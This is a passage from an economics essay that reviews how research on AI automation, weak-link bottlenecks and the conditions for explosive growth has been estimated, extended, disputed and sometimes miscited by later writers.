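The chapter gives no estimate of how strongly weak links restrain growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to estimate this for the United States in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The NBER issued their working paper in November 2026, after drafts in January and March with different numbers.

In their model, either capital or labour can do each task, with its own productivity at that task. Machines can therefore keep improving at tasks they have already taken over, which the balanced-growth result in the original goods model had to exclude. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch yields no immediate gain. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If machines improve 3 percentage points a year faster, their productivity relative to workers' doubles in about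 23 years.

In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti combine official data on American industries with their own estimates of which tasks firms automated in each year. They obtained those estimates by questioning ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. They find that the productivity of capital at individual tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines went on improving at those tasks, private businesses would have lost 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. (Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined input of capital and labour.)

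These numbers are not very stable. In January, Jones and Tonetti had put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more and the loss at essentially all productivity growth. They warned that the ChatGPT estimates were the weakest part of their results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. All these estimates give automation a large role, but its exact size is uncertain.

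For the future, they assume that automation produces ideas, which lead to further automation. The March draft simulates two cases. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the entire economy comes to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. In the January draft, output was 4 percent above its previous trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. The result was nearly the same for 75 years whether machines eventually took over every task or left a few to people forever.

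Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks well below one. The business writer Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites two figures from their paper. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent. If they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent. Assuming workers and machines stay where they are, a loss of that size implies an elasticity of about 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the loss would be 8 percent. Even at 0.2, the loss shrinks to about 6 percent once workers and machines can move to the damaged tasks, so the 68 percent figure applies only to a sudden failure, before they have moved.

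An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks is lower than the 0.4 to 0.5 that Young estimated in 2025 between capital and labour, but the two measure different things. When wages rise, firms automate more tasks, so capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

Jones illustrates the weak links with software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. An infinite amount of it would make the country only 2 percent richer. This figure corresponds to the first row of the table, with an elasticity of 0.5 and programmers staying in their jobs. If they moved to other work, the gain would be 4 percent. The example deliberately leaves out any new tasks that unlimited software could take over and any discoveries it could help make, both of which the full simulations include.

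In the essay, Jones still expects AI to change the world much more over 30 years than the internet did, with growth possibly above 5 percent a year once AI has automated almost all the weak links. The harm could come sooner than the benefits, since damage to one essential link, such as the financial system, can be very costly. The essay appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. According to its author note, Anthropic approached Jones about a job when the text was already in proof, and since 30 June he has been on leave from Stanford and the NBER as a paid employee of the company.

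### The speed of automation

The main reply to Jones and Tonetti is that automation will arrive sooner than they project. On their fastest path, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent by then. The blogger attributes the difference to earlier automation and also disputes how much constraints will limit growth.

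Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests that the model's own assumptions may cause the slow path. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, but real firms would have strong reasons to direct research at their bottlenecks. The model also does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent an AI that improves itself. Its parameters come from more than 40 years of data, and AI may change them, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI.

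Coey was writing about the January draft. The computer-industry simulation in the March draft addresses part of the criticism by letting rapid automation spread everywhere, but it does not address the point about directed research. If firms can aim innovation at the weakest links, those links will improve faster than the historical averages imply. Digital workers would make less difference by themselves, since capital in the model can already replace people completely at a task. Their effect depends on how soon they become good and cheap enough at the tasks that people still do. Coey acknowledges that proposing such extensions is far easier than building them.

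Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are growing explosively, but they still think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. That is roughly twice the American average of the past 150 years and well above the 2.5 percent that Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation reaches only in 2075.

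## How later writers on AI and growth use the paper

Later writers cite Aghion, Jones and Jones both for the claim that AI could make growth explode and for the claim that bottlenecks will prevent it. The paper derives conditions for both outcomes but doesn't estimate which conditions hold, so a citation for either claim is accurate if it includes the relevant conditions. On research, for example, Aghion and colleagues write in their introduction only that weak links "can prevent explosive growth".

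### Davidson's report and a reply from one of the authors

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimates about a 30 percent chance that annual growth in world output will exceed 30 percent before 2100. Until about 1880, he argues, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children. AI systems able to do any human job would restore it, because extra output could then pay for more AI workers.

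Davidson draws on the paper's result that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and that a lasting increase requires either continuing or complete automation. This result is correct as long as tasks substitute poorly for one another. He also treats the paper's bottlenecks as objections to his own view and finds them partly convincing.

Davidson's answers go further than the paper does. Like Erdil and Besiroglu later, he argues that growth could be explosive for a long time before the remaining human tasks, such as care, limited it. If ideas became too hard to find for automated research to speed up growth, the automated researchers might still work out how to automate goods production. Growth would then explode at any value of φ, as Trammell also pointed out. Davidson's argument needs the extra premise that automating research leads to automating everything else.

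On physical limits, Davidson notes that a fully automated economy could keep growing fast by building more machines. He adds that no essential task seems to have hit a limit so far, because productivity has kept rising. Rising productivity is weaker evidence than he suggests. A task close to its limit would appear in the statistics as a sector that improves slowly and takes a growing share of spending, and many sectors fit that description.

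Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the paper, reviewed the report and thought growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely. He cited the paper for most of his technological reasons and added examples. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, but corn is now so cheap that harvesting it faster has little effect on GDP. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. An AI that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for one to be built. Jones also objected to the scale of the forecast, because growth of 30 percent a year for 25 years would multiply income about 700 times, whereas American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive.

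Davidson replied that very large increases might not require new kinds of infrastructure. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, so if everyone could consume what people who spend $1 million a year consume, consumption would rise a hundredfold, equal to about 18 years of growth at 30 percent. It is hard to see how this could happen easily, since such people presumably buy a good deal of housing, land and travel. He is more convincing when he suggests that AI could supply expert medical advice, teaching or legal work in huge quantities with little besides computers. Neither of them disputes the model, but they disagree about how far output can rise before the bottlenecks bind, which the paper does not estimate.

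### A review and a set of scenarios

In their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu accurately cite the paper for the claims that automated research could bring faster growth or a singularity "under certain conditions", and that Baumol effects could limit growth even with nearly complete automation. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

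In one argument, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that people can accumulate some inputs to production, such as machines and AI workers, but not others. Using American data on how fast ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth explodes if the accumulable inputs have a weight of more than 68 percent. The condition for partial automation in Aghion, Jones and Jones's third example gives the same threshold for goods when research is fully automated and φ is −2.1.

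The review is less exact about Davidson's estimate. It presents his 30 percent as conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI, but his report gives roughly 30 percent as the overall probability and "more than a third" as the conditional one.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, take their "business-as-usual" scenario from the paper. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can.) In this scenario, machines take over a constant fraction, θ, of the remaining tasks each period. Aghion, Jones and Jones simply assumed that θ was constant, but Korinek and Suh offer a possible reason. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. If the threshold doubles every two years and each doubling covers another 2 percent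 of the remaining tasks, θ is about 1 percent a year. This explanation requires a particular distribution of difficulty among tasks, with a long tail of very hard ones, and that distribution itself needs explaining.

Korinek and Suh then consider the case without that tail. The human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be a hardest human task, which machines would reach at a definite date. They simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, based on a guess by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023. Growth becomes up to ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual case, and wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. Wages can also collapse earlier if automation advances faster than capital accumulates and labour stops being scarce.

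When they add automated innovation, output can reach a growth singularity, a Type II explosion in the paper's terms. When they add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth can end in stagnation. The citation therefore supports their slowest scenario, while the fast ones follow from assumptions they make themselves about the hardest tasks and when machines can do them.

### Research sectors that feed each other

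Davidson noted in 2021 that a low φ for the whole economy could hide higher values in the industries that matter most. He cited estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, compared with about −2 for the American economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds a general model around such differences, with many research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in others more productive.

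An invented example with two sectors shows why the links between them matter. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software eventually brings a further 0.6 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips brings a further 0.6 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. Either sector alone would lose momentum, because each round of improvement would be only 0.6 times the last. But if both improve by 1 percent, the next round brings 1.1 percent in both, and growth explodes because each round is larger than the last.

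Davidson and colleagues add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Their condition for explosive growth is that the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast of when a singularity will happen.

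In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, the same economists explain another of their results, that automating 13 percent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth and automating 8 percent would double the economy's balanced growth path. The effect rises steeply because each improvement leads to further improvements. If each one leads to another half as large, the total is twice the original improvement. If the next is nine tenths as large, the total is ten times the original, and at a ratio of one the total has no limit.

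Aghion, Jones and Jones's condition for partial automation gives a threshold of 75 percent when φ is −2 and the automated shares in goods and research are equal, compared with 13 percent in Davidson and colleagues. Both results assume an elasticity of exactly one between tasks, but they differ in how strongly ideas feed back into further ideas. The older condition would give 13 percent if φ were about 0.85. The two thresholds may also cover different sets of tasks. If ordinary machines already did a third of all tasks and AI took over 13 percent of the rest, the automated total would be 42 percent. Even then, φ would have to be about 0.28, far above the aggregate American estimate, so most of the gap must come from the links between sectors and how Davidson and colleagues calibrate them. The 2019 condition neither implies nor contradicts the 13 percent figure.

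The column acknowledges that the shared assumption rules out bottlenecks. If the elasticity were below one, AI workers would become less valuable as their number grew, just as capital did in the goods model, and the acceleration would fade.

### How fast is fast enough

Davidson and colleagues also say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. This is compatible with Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose paper shows that growth cannot explode if people must do some essential task forever. That result does not cover an economy in which people always have some task left to do but every task is eventually automated.

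In an example from the 2021 report, machines automate half of the remaining tasks in the first year, two thirds of what is left in the second and three quarters in the third. This leaves people with 50 percent, 17 percent and then 4 percent of tasks. With ρ = −1, labour becomes 4, 36 and 576 times as effective as it was at the start, so it grows by a larger proportion each year. In the paper's balanced case, machines automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and growth is steady. Coefficient Giving's report adds that growth can keep rising only if machines also improve at the tasks they already do. Otherwise the rate at which the economy can accumulate capital limits growth, to 16 percent a year in the earlier example.

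Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the required speed for AI research by applying the 2019 task model to it, with computing power in place of capital and the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. Better AI can do a larger share of the research tasks (capability) and gets more work out of each chip (efficiency). A self-sustaining acceleration requires enough of both, because greater capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, while greater efficiency alone leaves the tasks humans still do as weak links.

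The condition requires the effective supply of computing power to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. The amount of research that would be possible if computing power were unlimited and only human tasks held it back must also more than double. Tadepalli uses data on recent AI progress to estimate 1.07 doublings for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

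In this model, automation results from technological progress, whereas Aghion, Jones and Jones took the pace of automation as given, an assumption Trammell had criticized. The estimates are fragile, though. The capability estimate relies on the length of tasks that AI models can complete and on an assumption about how many very long tasks there are. The model also covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could still prevent an explosion. The model concerns progress in AI, which need not raise GDP at the same speed.

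### The case for restraint

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace until it far exceeds human intelligence. Much of his reasoning parallels the paper's list of objections. He says that good ideas get harder to find and that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. However, the growing difficulty of finding ideas rules out acceleration only if φ for AI research is zero or below, and the estimate for machine-learning software is well above zero. The bottleneck argument is stronger, but it holds only if some essential part of AI research stays slow.

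Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will exceed 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years, share the paper's reasoning but start from an ordinary textbook growth model. They readily agree that the model can produce explosive growth, because automation removes labour as a bottleneck. Their case is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once:

- automation is fast and covers the whole economy;
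- people go on spending heavily on whatever machines produce;
- there are buyers for the output, and firms invest to produce it;
- cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much of the value;
- AI automates research and makes technology itself grow explosively.

The assumption about spending fails if tasks are weak links. But the 2019 models don't include a lack of buyers or cyber attacks, so the paper can't be cited on either. The models also don't require explosive technology, because with complete automation of goods production, growth keeps rising even if ideas arrive at a steady rate. In the earlier example, however, growth took 70 years to reach 10 percent this way, so Moll and Imas's argument has some merit over 10 to 15 years.

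They also ask readers to think about levels of income before growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, and growth of 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten over the same period. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a weaker claim than their argument, since a year of 12 percent growth would contradict the argument but they would not lose the bet.

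Charles Jones draws two lessons from the paper in *AI and Our Economic Future*. He considers an acceleration of growth "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to slow it.

### When a condition becomes a finding

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, drop the condition when they summarise the paper as showing that AI could in principle lead to a singularity but that "in fact growth remains bounded" by the sectors that are hard to improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote only that growth "can" remain bounded, in both the 2017 working paper and the printed chapter, and their evidence on industries and robots does not test whether future growth has a bound. Bazzichi and colleagues then contrast the paper with Davidson and colleagues' work, in which a singularity is possible, although it is also possible in Aghion, Jones and Jones's paper.

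The slip does not undermine their own results, which concern the kind of research firms choose. AI helps firms combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps competitors replace the resulting products sooner. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms may first attempt more radical combinations and later retreat to incremental ones. This result develops the worry about creative destruction in the 2019 appendix, except that research becomes less ambitious instead of disappearing. Their research tasks combine with an elasticity of exactly one, so their model does not include the weak links they cite as a fact.

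The paper's presentation may encourage such readings. Benzell and Trammell evaluated the paper for the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. Benzell gave it 80 out of 100 overall and Trammell gave it 92. Benzell criticised the fixed saving rate and suggested adding a small table of existing estimates of the key parameters. This would have helped readers distinguish the conditions the paper's results depend on from evidence that those conditions hold.

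Trammell called it the best economics paper so far on its subject, but he complained that it plays down its most radical results. It gives examples of explosive growth but never quite states the result for complete automation, and it ends the discussion with objections. In the conclusion, the only paragraph on explosive growth calls it a "(theoretical) possibility" and mostly lists reasons why it might not happen. Trammell suspected that the authors expected economists to react badly to models in which machines fully replace labour. If so, he thought they may have been too cautious, since Patrick Francois, the discussant, readily accepted that general AI might come soon.

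The Unjournal's summary of the paper, which an AI drafted and an editor checked, omits a condition. According to the summary, a Type I explosion means that growth rises without bound as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. But in the paper's best-known simulation, the share approaches 100 percent and growth settles at 2 percent.

Aghion, Jones and Jones thanked both reviewers for "many excellent points" and wrote that "we agree with them all". That includes the complaint about emphasis, but they can hardly have meant "all" literally, because Trammell and Benzell contradict each other on whether the capital share has risen.
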